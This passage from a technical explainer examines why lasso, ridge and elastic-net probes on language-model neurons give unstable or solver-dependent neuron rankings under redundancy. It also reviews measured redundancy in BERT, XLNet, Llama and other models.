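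If one copy has the whole 0.9, it ranks first, the separate neuron ranks second, and the other nine copies have zero weight. If all ten copies have 0.09, the separate neuron ranks first. At most four copies can have weights above the separate neuron's 0.2, so it can rank anywhere from first to fifth. The number of neurons with nonzero weights can range from two to eleven, so it doesn't show whether the network stores the signal in a few neurons or in many. Which of these minima a researcher gets depends on the solver.

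Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions to a given problem make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no neuron can have a positive weight in one and a negative weight in another. This consistency of sign is an advantage over unpenalized regression, where redundancy can make a weight's sign arbitrary as well as its size.

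He also shows how to compute the range that each weight takes over all the solutions, using linear programming (a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints). He calls a variable dispensable if its range includes zero and indispensable if it doesn't. In the eleven-neuron example, each copy's weight can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so each copy is dispensable. The separate neuron's weight is always 0.2, so it is indispensable. Each copy is dispensable because another copy can replace it, not because the copies matter less. The probe still needs at least one of the ten copies, but any of them will do.

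Tibshirani's own example shows that the ranges can be wide when no two variables are identical. His target is $y = -x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and a fourth variable is the average of $x_2$ and $x_3$. At $\lambda = 1$ (his loss is a sum over five observations, so the value isn't comparable with those above), the ranges are:

| Variable | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −0.89 | −0.89 |
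| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.62 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 1.25 |

So $x_4$ can have the largest weight or zero weight. But $x_2$ is indispensable, even though $x_3$ and $x_4$ together determine it ($x_2 = 2x_4 - x_3$). Replacing $x_2$ completely would require a negative weight on $x_3$, which would raise the sum of absolute weights.

Exact ties like these are unusual with real activations. Tibshirani proves that if the inputs come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one, for both linear and logistic regression, even with far more neurons than examples. Ties require exact copies, exact linear combinations, or inputs that take only certain values, such as rounded or thresholded activations. Even exact copies don't always cause a tie. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives an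 example where two columns are identical but the solution is always unique. Two other columns together can replace either copy at a lower penalty, so both copies always get a weight of zero.

A unique lasso solution can still have a misleading number of nonzero weights. It can't have more of them than there are training examples. Zou and Hastie's training set had 38 samples from leukemia patients, so the lasso could select at most 38 genes, whereas their best elastic net used 45. Cavus and colleagues trained a lasso probe on biomedical questions that predicts well with eight feedforward units. This shows that eight units are enough, but not that the other units lack the information.

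### The elastic net and the grouping theorem

Zou and Hastie prove that adding any amount of ridge penalty to the lasso makes the split among exact copies unique. If two identical neurons had different weights, replacing both weights with their average would leave every prediction unchanged but lower the sum of squares, so the original weights couldn't have been optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the loss, so it also covers logistic probes.

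Their grouping theorem extends the result to neurons that are similar but not identical. In the scaling used here, it states that if two neurons with correlation $\rho$ have nonzero weights of the same sign, then

$$|w_i - w_j| \le \frac{s_y}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the target. The proof takes three steps. Let $r$ be the residual, the part of the target that the probe fails to predict. At the minimum, every neuron with a positive weight satisfies

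$$\mathrm{mean}(z_i r) = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 w_i$$

Subtracting the same equation for neuron $j$ removes the lasso term:

$$\lambda_2\,(w_i - w_j) = \mathrm{mean}\big[(z_i - z_j)\,r\big]$$

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of $z_i - z_j$, which is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, times the root mean square of the residual. That root mean square is at most $s_y$, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would give a better fit.

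The same steps work if one of the two weights is zero, so the theorem also limits the size of a neuron's weight when its near-copy has none. For a logistic probe with an averaged loss, the residual on each example is the label minus the predicted probability. This difference is at most 1 in absolute value, so the bound holds with 1 in place of $s_y$.

At $\rho = 0.99$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the bound allows the weights of two near-copies in the example to differ by up to 0.15, which is more than either weight is likely to be. In practice the difference will be smaller, because the probe's residual is much smaller than $s_y$. With a residual of about 0.27, as in the elastic net fit below, the limit falls to about 0.04. But when $\lambda_2$ is small, the theorem guarantees very little.

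The elastic net does not remove the dilution, though. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the weights in the eleven-neuron example are

$$w = \frac{1-\lambda_1}{10+\lambda_2} = \frac{0.9}{11} \approx 0.082, \qquad v = \frac{0.3-\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} = \frac{0.2}{2} = 0.10$$

The split is now unique and treats all the copies alike, but every copy still ranks below the separate neuron. This order is no more robust than before. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 0.2 puts the copies first, with a weight of 0.073 each against 0.05 for the separate neuron. Raising $\lambda_2$ above about 1.57 also puts the copies first. Zou and Hastie recommend multiplying the finished weights by $1+\lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage, but this doesn't change the ranking because every weight is multiplied by the same number.

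### When the copies are close but not exact

Suppose the ten neurons are no longer identical. Each is now a mixture of $s$ and some noise of its own, so that any two have correlation $\rho$. With plenty of data, ridge gives each of them the weight

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1+9\rho+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is 0.091 for $\rho = 0.99$, 0.097 for $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.109 for $\rho = 0.5$. All three are below the separate neuron's 0.15, so dilution doesn't require near-copies. Sampling noise makes weights erratic mainly when correlations are close to 1, but each neuron in a group of ten with pairwise correlations of 0.5 ranks below a single neuron with a much weaker signal.

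The bigger change is in the lasso. Its solution is now unique, and with unlimited data it would divide the weight equally among the ten neurons. With limited data it usually doesn't, because small accidents in the sample decide the split. For neurons in such a group with nonzero weights of the same sign,

$$w_i - w_j = \frac{c_i - c_j}{1-\rho+\lambda_2}$$

where $c_i$ is again the neuron's covariance with the target. Under a pure lasso, $\lambda_2$ is zero, so the gap between two covariances is divided by $1-\rho$, exactly as in unpenalized regression. The lasso penalty lowers both weights equally and does nothing to bring them together.

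At $\rho = 0.99$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, an even split would give each neuron a weight of about 0.09. With noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples, as in the earlier two-neuron regression, two covariances typically differ by 0.0045 by chance. This makes the two weights differ by 0.45, five times the weight each neuron would get from an even split. The lasso doesn't give these neurons weights of opposite sign to fit such small differences, so most of them end up at zero and a few take nearly all the weight. This is why Friedman and colleagues describe the lasso as "somewhat indifferent" to very correlated predictors and say that it tends to pick one and ignore the rest.

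With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the same chance gap of 0.0045 separates the weights by only 0.004. The ridge part evens out the weights only if it is large compared with $1-\rho$. Friedman and colleagues suggest that an elastic net with a trace of ridge behaves like the lasso without its degeneracies. This holds for exact copies, but at $\rho = 0.99$, setting $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ raises the divisor only from 0.010 to 0.011. A ridge penalty as weak as the $10^{-5}$ that Dalvi and colleagues chose can even out the weights only of neurons that are almost exact duplicates.

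In a simulation by Zou and Hastie, the lasso dropped relevant variables in this way. They generated 40 variables, of which 15 influenced the target. The 15 formed three groups of five, with correlations of about 0.99 within each group. From 50 training examples, the lasso selected a median of 11 variables, so it must usually have missed at least four of the 15. The elastic net selected a median of 16 and predicted better, with a median error of 34.5 against the lasso's 46.6.

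The correlation doesn't have to be that high. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated medical risk models with four predictors whose pairwise correlations were 0.8, and suggests that the lasso and related methods can select a random subset of the four. This would be hard to detect from accuracy, since with three events per predictor the median C-statistic (the same quantity as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.868 for the lasso and 0.872 for ridge.

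### How to read a regularization path

Since the ranking depends on the strength of the penalty, some researchers look at a range of strengths. A regularization path shows how every neuron's weight changes as the penalty weakens. Friedman and colleagues compute one by starting at the smallest penalty that sets every weight to zero, then lowering it in about 100 steps and using each solution as the starting point for the next. With a lasso or elastic net penalty, neurons enter the path one after another as their weights become nonzero.

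For the eleven neurons, the ten copies share their weight evenly along one lasso path, and a single copy has all of it along another, equally good path. Tibshirani proves that as the ridge part of an elastic net vanishes, its solution converges to the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is the one with even sharing.

| Lasso strength λ₁ | Each copy, even split | One copy, if it has everything | Separate neuron |
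|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| close to 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Under the even split, the copies enter first, but the separate neuron's weight overtakes each of theirs at a penalty strength of about 0.22. Order of entry and final weight therefore give opposite rankings. If one copy takes all the weight the copies would otherwise share, it ranks first by both measures, but the other nine never enter.

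A neuron may enter the probe late because it carries little information, or because an earlier neuron carries the same information. The first neuron to enter is always the one with the largest covariance with the target. After that, order of entry depends on each neuron's covariance with the *residual*, which is small for a near-copy of a neuron already in the probe. Suppose the first neuron has a covariance of 1.0 with the target, and a second has a covariance of 0.992 with the target and a correlation of 0.99 with the first. Under a pure lasso, the second enters only when the penalty strength has fallen to 0.2, after the separate neuron, whose covariance with the target is only 0.3.

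The shape of the path helps to tell these cases apart. The other weights keep growing at the same rate when an uncorrelated neuron enters, but when the near-copy enters, the first neuron's weight grows only about half as fast because the two now share the increase. A bend in one neuron's path where another enters is therefore a sign that they overlap. A larger ridge part makes overlap easier to see. In a simulation by Zou and Hastie with two groups of three near-duplicates, the lasso paths were erratic and did not reveal the groups, but with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ the weights in each group moved together.

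Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, applied regularization paths to neural networks on a large scale. In trained image and text classifiers, they replaced the last layer, which computes the class scores from a vector of activations, with a linear classifier trained with an elastic net. The neurons here are the coordinates of that vector, which they call deep features. From each path they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on validation data. For an image classifier with 2,048 such neurons, using about 20 per class lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

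Wong and colleagues also propose using the order of entry to measure how important each neuron is in the original network. In their examples, neurons that enter early seem to match the class better, judging by the images that activate them. This is some evidence that early neurons are meaningful, but it doesn't show that late ones aren't. They consider correlated neurons too, and expect the ridge part of the penalty to make them enter at the same time, but that depends on its size. In the timing tests of their solver they set $\alpha = 0.99$, which makes the penalty almost a pure lasso. The near-copy in the example above then enters at a strength of about 0.45, before the separate neuron but roughly 12 steps after the first neuron on a 100-step path like theirs. With $\lambda_2$ fixed at 1, it would enter at 0.98, almost immediately after the first.

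Their accuracy tests show how differently a dense and a sparse layer can distribute weight over the same neurons. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, the original dense layer scored 91.5%. It scored 53.1%, barely above chance, using only its five highest-weight neurons, and 91.3% without them. The sparse layer scored 90.4% with only its own top five, and 50.9% without them. Because it puts little or no weight on the remaining neurons, it would fail without its top five even if the others carried the same information. Its failure therefore doesn't show that only those five neurons carry information about sentiment.

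## Why do a new sample or another solver give different top neurons?

Even with the same type and strength of penalty, the top neurons can differ between runs. New training examples change the covariances that determine the weights. Even on the same examples, a different solver (the algorithm that searches for the best weights) can return different weights.

### Near-ties between neurons

Sampling noise matters most when two neurons are almost equally correlated with the label, because the lasso path starts with whichever has the larger correlation in the sample. Suppose two neurons have correlations of 0.11 and 0.10 with the label and 0.95 with each other, and there are $n = 1000$ training examples. The standard error of the gap between the two label correlations is about

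$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1000}} = 0.01$$

The true gap is 0.01, the same as the standard error, so the order reverses whenever noise lowers the estimated gap by more than one standard error. That happens in about 16% of fresh samples. Getting this down to 5% would take about 2,700 examples.

In a larger group of correlated neurons, more neurons can enter ahead of the best one. If nine neurons have a label correlation of 0.10 and one has 0.11, and all ten are correlated with each other at 0.95, the best one enters first in only about 48% of samples.

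When two neurons are nearly tied, the one with the slightly weaker label correlation can disappear from the ranking altogether. If the sample correlations equal the true ones, a linear probe gives the second neuron no weight until the penalty strength has fallen from 0.11 to about 0.002. Its weight is then negative, because its label correlation of 0.10 is slightly below the 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.1045 expected from the first neuron alone. In samples where the order reverses, the first neuron enters later instead.

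Adding a ridge penalty to an L1 penalty gives the elastic net, which makes the probe more likely to keep both neurons in a correlated pair. But *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* points out that the elastic net groups variables by their correlations with each other, not by their association with the outcome. A neuron can therefore be among the top neurons largely because it is correlated with another one.

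### When more data helps: the irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso finds the right variables given enough data. They assume that the target is a linear combination of some relevant variables plus noise, and that all other variables have a true weight of zero. Let $C_{11}$ contain the correlations among the relevant neurons, $C_{21}$ the correlations of the irrelevant neurons with the relevant ones, and $w_{(1)}$ the true weights of the relevant neurons. The irrepresentable condition is that, for every irrelevant neuron,

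$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{(1)})\,\right| \le 1-\eta$$

for some margin $\eta > 0$. To check it, regress the irrelevant neuron on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, and add up the results. The total must stay below 1 in absolute value.

With a fixed number of neurons, the probability of selecting exactly the right neurons with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow, provided the condition holds and the penalty weakens at a suitable rate. If the total is 1 or more for some irrelevant neuron, no penalty strength can make this probability approach 1, even one chosen with hindsight for each sample.

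Moderate correlations can break the condition. Take two independent relevant neurons, each with a true weight of 1, and an irrelevant neuron whose correlation with each is 0.6. The irrelevant neuron's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Its covariance with the target is also 1.2, compared with 1.0 for each relevant neuron, so it enters the path first. With unlimited data, it has the largest weight at every penalty strength between about 0.47 and 1.2. Below about 0.47, the relevant neurons have larger weights, but the irrelevant neuron's weight reaches zero only when the penalty does. If the relevant neurons had weights of 1 and −1, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold.

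If a single irrelevant neuron has a correlation of 0.99 with the only relevant one, the total is 0.99, so the condition holds by only 0.01. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ with noise of variance 1, the irrelevant neuron still gets a nonzero weight in about 41% of samples of 1,000 examples, and it takes about 54,000 examples to reduce this to 5%. For an exact copy, the total is 1 and collecting more data does not help.

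The theorem also assumes that there is a correct set of neurons to find. In probing, labels usually come from annotators or taggers, not from a few of the network's neurons. If ten neurons carry the same signal, nothing in the data makes one of them relevant and the other nine irrelevant.

### How the solver chooses among duplicates

The earlier example, with ten identical neurons, one separate neuron and a lasso strength of 0.1, can be solved with scikit-learn's *Lasso* or with glmnet, by Friedman and colleagues. Both use coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. For neuron $j$, the solver subtracts the other neurons' contributions from the target and computes the covariance of $z_j$ with the remainder. It then moves this covariance toward zero by $\lambda_1$, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is below $\lambda_1$, and uses the result as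 the new weight.

All weights start at zero. The first copy has a covariance of 1.0 with the target, and subtracting the penalty of 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.9. That leaves 0.1 of the signal for the second copy, so subtracting the penalty gives it a weight of exactly zero. The same happens to the other eight copies. The separate neuron gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A second pass changes none of the weights, so the solver stops at an exact minimum.

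If the researcher reverses the order of the columns, the tenth copy gets the weight of 0.9 instead. The basic usage example in scikit-learn's lasso documentation shows the same behavior: it fits two identical columns and prints weights of 0.85 and 0. By default, the solver updates the weights in column order. It can also pick the next weight to update at random, in which case the random seed determines which copy gets the weight.

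Other solvers divide the weight differently. An algorithm called LARS follows the lasso path from one change of slope to the next, and Tibshirani extends it to work with duplicates as well. Among equally good solutions, the extended version always returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, so each copy gets 0.09.

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to its neuron's covariance with the current residual, so identical neurons get identical changes. If the weights start at zero and there is no penalty, the ten copies have equal weights at every step and end at 0.1 each.

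| Method | One copy | Each of the other nine | Separate neuron | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, coordinate descent | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | the copy updated first |
| Lasso, LARS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 | separate neuron |
| No penalty, coordinate descent | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | the copy updated first |
| No penalty, gradient descent from zero | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | separate neuron |

The initial weights also affect which neurons rank highest. Without a penalty, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights of two exact copies, so the random seed used for initialization determines which one ranks higher. A ridge penalty shrinks the difference, but a weak one does so slowly. With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-5}$ and a learning rate of 0.01, halving the difference takes about 7 million steps.

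### Stopping rules, seeds and intercepts

Nearly identical neurons usually have a unique best set of weights, but a solver can stop before reaching it. Suppose two neurons each have a covariance of 0.5 with the target and a correlation of 0.99 with each other. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the best weights are about 0.20 each. After one pass of coordinate descent, the weights are 0.400 and 0.004, and each further pass reduces the difference between them by only 2%.

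scikit-learn lets its lasso solver stop once the largest update in a pass is at most 0.0001 times the largest weight, provided that a second check on the objective also passes. In this example, that takes about 260 passes and leaves the two weights about 1% apart. At a correlation of 0.9999, the updates are so small from the start that the solver stops after a few passes, with nearly all the weight on the neuron it updated first.

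Logistic probes have the same weakness. According to scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, lbfgs, the default solver in *LogisticRegression*, stops once no component of the gradient exceeds a tolerance, 0.0001 by default. But where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient is small even far from the minimum. For two neurons with $\rho = 0.99$, no penalty and a loss averaged over examples, this rule can leave one weight 0.04 too high and the other 0.04 too low when the predicted probabilities are near ½. If the probe classifies most examples with probability 0.99, the errors can be about 25 times larger. The sum of the weights is about 200 times more precise than their difference, so the errors are hard to detect from the predictions.

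Changing the penalty often means changing the solver, so a comparison between a ridge probe and a lasso probe usually compares two solvers too. In scikit-learn, lbfgs supports ridge but not the lasso, which needs liblinear or saga, and only saga supports the elastic net. The random seed has no effect on lbfgs, but liblinear and saga use it to shuffle the data. The documentation says that slightly different results on the same data are "not uncommon" and recommends a smaller tolerance if they occur. The official scikit-learn example *Regularization path of L1- Logistic Regression* sets a low tolerance for this reason before collecting the weights.

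If the probe has a constant $b$, liblinear and saga won't agree exactly at any tolerance, because only liblinear penalizes the constant. It treats the constant as the weight of an extra input with a fixed value, and penalizes it like any other weight. This matters when one class is rare. If 5% of examples are positive, a probe without neurons needs a constant of about −2.9, which a strong penalty discourages. On unstandardized activations, a weight of −0.06 on a neuron with mean 50 and standard deviation 1 gives nearly the same shift. Such a neuron can enter the probe even if it carries no information about the concept. Standardizing the activations prevents this, and raising `intercept_scaling` reduces the penalty on the constant.

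### Scale can settle a tie

A ranking can also be reproducible merely because the neurons differ in scale. Suppose one of the ten copies has activations twice as large as the others and the researcher does not standardize them. This copy needs half the weight to make the same contribution, so it incurs half the lasso penalty. The solution is now unique, with a weight of 0.475 on the larger copy and zero on the other nine. Coordinate descent reaches it from any column order, although it needs 19 passes if it updates a smaller copy first.

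If one of ten otherwise identical neurons has twice the activation of the others, an L1-penalized probe puts all its weight on that neuron. Every seed, solver and fresh sample then selects the same neuron, even though the other nine carry the same information. The difference in scale may also be arbitrary, because in a feedforward layer with the ReLU nonlinearity (which sets negative values to zero), one can double a unit's activation and halve the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes. A ridge penalty favors the larger copy less strongly, giving it twice the weight of each of the others. Standardizing the activations restores the tie under L1, so the selected neuron again depends on the solver.

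### Telling non-uniqueness from incomplete convergence

When two solvers give different weights for the same data and objective, either several sets of weights are equally good or at least one solver stopped too early. A solver can stop too early without giving a convergence warning. In *logistic regression results are not stable between solvers*, Presles (2019) fitted almost unpenalized logistic regressions to 160 examples with 45 standardized features. The solvers lbfgs and saga gave different predictions, although neither produced a warning or reached its iteration limit. On scikit-learn's mailing list, developers traced the problem to saga, which needed 196,000 passes in one run. A larger penalty or more data made the weights agree. In *No convergence warning in logistic regression*, Ben reports that scikit-learn and another package, statsmodels, gave different results only when the data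 were correlated, and that only statsmodels gave a warning.

For the lasso, the uniqueness results of Tibshirani give a practical test: two runs that differ in their predictions on the training data or in their sum of absolute weights can't both have converged. In his example where the fourth variable is the average of the second and third, two different algorithms gave these weights:

$$(-0.893,\ 0.620,\ 0.375,\ 0.497) \quad\text{and}\quad (-0.893,\ 0.869,\ 0.624,\ 0)$$

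The absolute weights add up to about 2.39 in both solutions. Removing the fourth variable and adding half its weight to each of the second and third turns the first solution into the second, up to rounding. Both algorithms have converged, but the data and penalty don't determine which of the two solutions an algorithm returns.

Near-copies can come very close to passing this test even when the solution is unique. With a correlation of 0.9999, putting all the weight on one neuron raises the objective by only about 0.000004 over an even split. Lowering the tolerance by a factor of 100 or more and rerunning with the columns in a different order then helps. If the weights move toward each other, the earlier runs stopped too early. The iteration limit must also be raised, because coordinate descent needs about 26,000 passes to bring these two weights within 1% of each other, and scikit-learn's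 lasso allows 1,000 by default.

A more direct check is to list every neuron whose covariance with the residual of a converged lasso probe equals $\lambda_1$ in absolute value, including neurons with zero weight. If no neuron on the list is a linear combination of the others, the solution is unique. In the eleven-neuron example, all ten copies have a covariance of exactly 0.1 with the residual, so the list includes the nine copies that coordinate descent left at zero.

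## How redundant are the neurons of real language models?

The examples so far used exact or near copies to keep the arithmetic simple. In real language models, strong overlap is well documented for probes that combine neurons from several layers. The evidence is less direct for probes on a single layer. Activations there vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, but that alone doesn't show how unstable a probe's weights are.

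### Three measurements that can disagree

Researchers measure redundancy in three ways. They compute the correlation between pairs of neurons, test how well all the other neurons together predict a given one (which the VIF measures), or count how many neurons they can drop before a probe loses accuracy, which is called task redundancy.

The earlier example of a neuron that averages 20 others had an infinite VIF, although no pairwise correlation exceeded 0.22. Task redundancy can also be high when both of the other measures are low. Suppose each of 768 neurons carries a faint trace of the same feature $f$ plus independent noise $g_j$:

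$$x_j = \sqrt{0.05}\,f + \sqrt{0.95}\,g_j$$

Every pairwise correlation is 0.05 and every VIF is about 1.05. The best linear combination of all 768 neurons explains 97.6% of the variance of $f$, and the best combination of a random half explains 95.3%. A researcher could therefore drop half the neurons and lose little information about $f$, even though the other neurons predict almost nothing about any one of them. The ranking would still be unstable even though the weights are well determined, because the true weights are all equal and the order of their estimates depends only on sampling noise.

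### BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues measured both correlation and task redundancy in the base versions of BERT and XLNet, two early transformers. They treated each hidden-state dimension in all 13 layers as a neuron. They computed the correlation $r$ between every pair of neurons, defined the pair's distance as $1-|r|$, and merged clusters of neurons as long as the average distance between the clusters was below a threshold. They then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained probes on these neurons.

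They did this for eleven tasks. Four of them label words. The other seven concern whole sentences, and for these they first fine-tuned the model and used only the activations at a special token that summarizes the input. The results for BERT, averaged over tasks, were:

| Distance threshold | Average absolute correlation needed to merge | Neurons left, word tasks | Neurons left, sentence tasks | Average score, all tasks |
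|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clustering) | – | 9,984 | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,811 | 8,793 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,566 | 6,289 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,211 | 3,708 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 1,885 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 402 | 805 | 72.5% |

Their main result, that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, uses a threshold of 0.7, which lets clusters merge when their average absolute correlation is only 0.3. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.3 have a VIF of 1.1, which barely affects their weights. The stricter thresholds matter more for probe weights. When merging requires an average correlation of 0.9 (a VIF of 5.3 for a pair), clustering still removes 32% of the neurons on word tasks and 12% on sentence tasks.

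Averaged over all eleven tasks, XLNet's figure is about 85%, as is BERT's. The higher figure of 92% that Dalvi and colleagues give for XLNet is an average over only the word tasks.

Much of this redundancy probably comes from combining layers. On the word tasks, about 792 BERT neurons remain at a threshold of 0.7 and 758 at 0.8, compared with 830 and 771 for XLNet. These counts are close to the 768 neurons in a single layer, probably because most clusters contain the same coordinate from different layers. The hidden state is a running sum, so a given coordinate in layer 6 tends to resemble the same coordinate in layer 7. Dalvi and colleagues don't list the members of these clusters, so this is an inference, but they report that at the 0.3 threshold, about 95% of clusters contain neurons from the same layer or from neighboring ones. If the inference is right, we can't conclude much from the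 85% figure about a probe trained on one layer.

Layers are also similar in newer models. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) compared the hidden states of layers 32 to 64 of OLMo-2 and found that three or four patterns dominate. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 65% of the total and the next for 17%. If a probe combines the hidden states of many layers, its inputs are therefore likely to include many near-copies.

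To measure task redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 9,984 neurons with an elastic net probe and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the full score. BERT needed 290 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, 750 for finding phrase boundaries, and only 10 for detecting duplicate questions. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that at least 92% of neurons can be removed "without any loss", but accuracy in part-of-speech tagging fell from 95.7% to 94.3%, which means about a third more errors. Some of the removed neurons are also irrelevant to the task rather than redundant, and irrelevant neurons don't make the other weights unstable.

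Random subsets give a better idea of how widely information is spread across a layer. Fan and colleagues trained probes on 100 random neurons out of the 768 in a BERT layer and averaged 92% accuracy on yes-or-no part-of-speech concepts, where guessing gives 50%. They warn that a probe can partly memorize the task, but we would also expect this result if many neurons carry some of the same information.

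### Feedforward units in newer models

Many recent studies look at the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue $e_k$ is the variance along one direction. With $p_k$ as its share of the total variance, two common summaries are

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k e_k\right)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2}, \qquad \text{entropy rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

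The participation ratio and the entropy rank both equal the number of neurons if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, while the entropy rank gives more weight to the many small ones.

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and measured the participation ratio and entropy rank of their feedforward units. In the largest model, with 3,072 units per layer, the participation ratio was 29 and the entropy rank was 717. Making the layers wider increased the entropy rank almost in proportion, but the participation ratio grew more slowly. The added units therefore mostly contributed directions with little variance.

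Neurons can have a low participation ratio without being collinear. For example, if 99 of 100 independent neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 100, the participation ratio is 1.02, although every VIF is 1. Collinear neurons can also have a high participation ratio. After standardization, 20 independent neurons and their average have a ratio of 19.2 out of a possible 21, yet all 21 have an infinite VIF.

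The VIF depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalues. If $e_k$ now stands for the eigenvalues of the *correlation* matrix, which treats all neurons as standardized, the average VIF of $d$ neurons is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \frac{1}{e_k}$$

Jha and Reagen write that in models such as Llama, the $k$-th eigenvalue typically falls off roughly as $k^{-1.1}$ to $k^{-1.3}$. If the correlation matrix followed the same rule, 3,072 units would have an average VIF between about 6 and 18. This estimate is rough because their eigenvalues come from unstandardized activations, and standardizing would probably make the fall less steep and the VIF lower. The rule may also fail for the smallest eigenvalues, which affect the VIF most. The estimate suggests that collinearity within a layer could well be large enough to matter, but a researcher would have to compute the VIFs to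 know.

Redundancy also varies between groups of units. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) divided the effective dimension of groups of feedforward units by the number of units in each group, so a lower value means more overlap. In five Pythia and GPT-2 models, the values were 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups and 0.72 to 0.81 for units that specialize in rare tokens. Units related to one concept can therefore overlap more than a random sample of units from the same model.

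### Hidden-state dimensions and differences between layers

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured the effective rank of feedforward units and of the hidden-state vectors that enter the feedforward network. In larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the effective rank was a smaller share of the vector's width. This suggests that larger models have proportionally more redundancy, but the measurement used a single dataset of short commonsense questions, which may activate only a limited number of directions however wide the model is.

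Models whose output vectors represent whole texts differ greatly in task redundancy. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that gte-Qwen2, which is built on a language model, lost only about 0.8 points on classification when it kept 128 dimensions, 3.6% of its total. E5-large lost about 13 points when it kept 128, even though that is 12.5% of its total. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found that dropping a random half of the dimensions caused only minor losses in retrieval and classification. As in the example with 768 neurons, such small losses don't imply that any two dimensions are highly correlated.

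Redundancy also seems to differ between layers. *DOTResize* (2025) counted the directions needed to hold 99% of the variance in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 4,096 hidden-state dimensions, but Mistral needed far fewer directions in many early layers. A few dimensions with very large variance in those layers could produce the same result without any collinearity.

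Fan and colleagues state that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated. They infer this because, in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, two relatives of BERT, rankings from ridge probes agreed unusually well with those from other methods. Their main analysis doesn't measure the correlations themselves. Dalvi and colleagues compared layers and found that the last two resemble each other much less than other neighboring pairs do. But a last layer that differs from the one before it can still have highly correlated neurons. Regressing each last-layer neuron on the others would test Fan and colleagues' claim directly.

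### Where the overlap comes from

Dropout is one possible cause of this redundancy. It silences random neurons during training, which favors networks that keep spare copies of their features. If dropout silences each neuron 10% of the time, a feature carried by one neuron is lost 10% of the time, but a feature carried by two is lost only 1% of the time. Dalvi and colleagues attribute redundancy to excess parameters and training choices in general. They didn't compare models trained with and without dropout, so we can't tell from their results how much dropout contributes.

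Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models spread one function over several neurons in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of feedforward units that work together. One group of six units, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing any one unit has almost no effect, but removing all six drastically changes the model's predictions on most prompts. They describe the group as "redundant voting". The result shows that the units can stand in for each other in the model's computation, but it doesn't show that their activations are correlated. If the activations are similar, a ridge probe would spread the group's weight across all six units.

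Very large activations can make two neurons correlated if they occur on the same tokens. Suppose two neurons are independent with a standard deviation of 1, except that both jump by 100 on the same 1% of tokens. Their correlation over all tokens is 0.99, but without that 1% it is zero. Recomputing the correlations without the extreme tokens shows whether this is happening.

### Correlation from the model or from the dataset?

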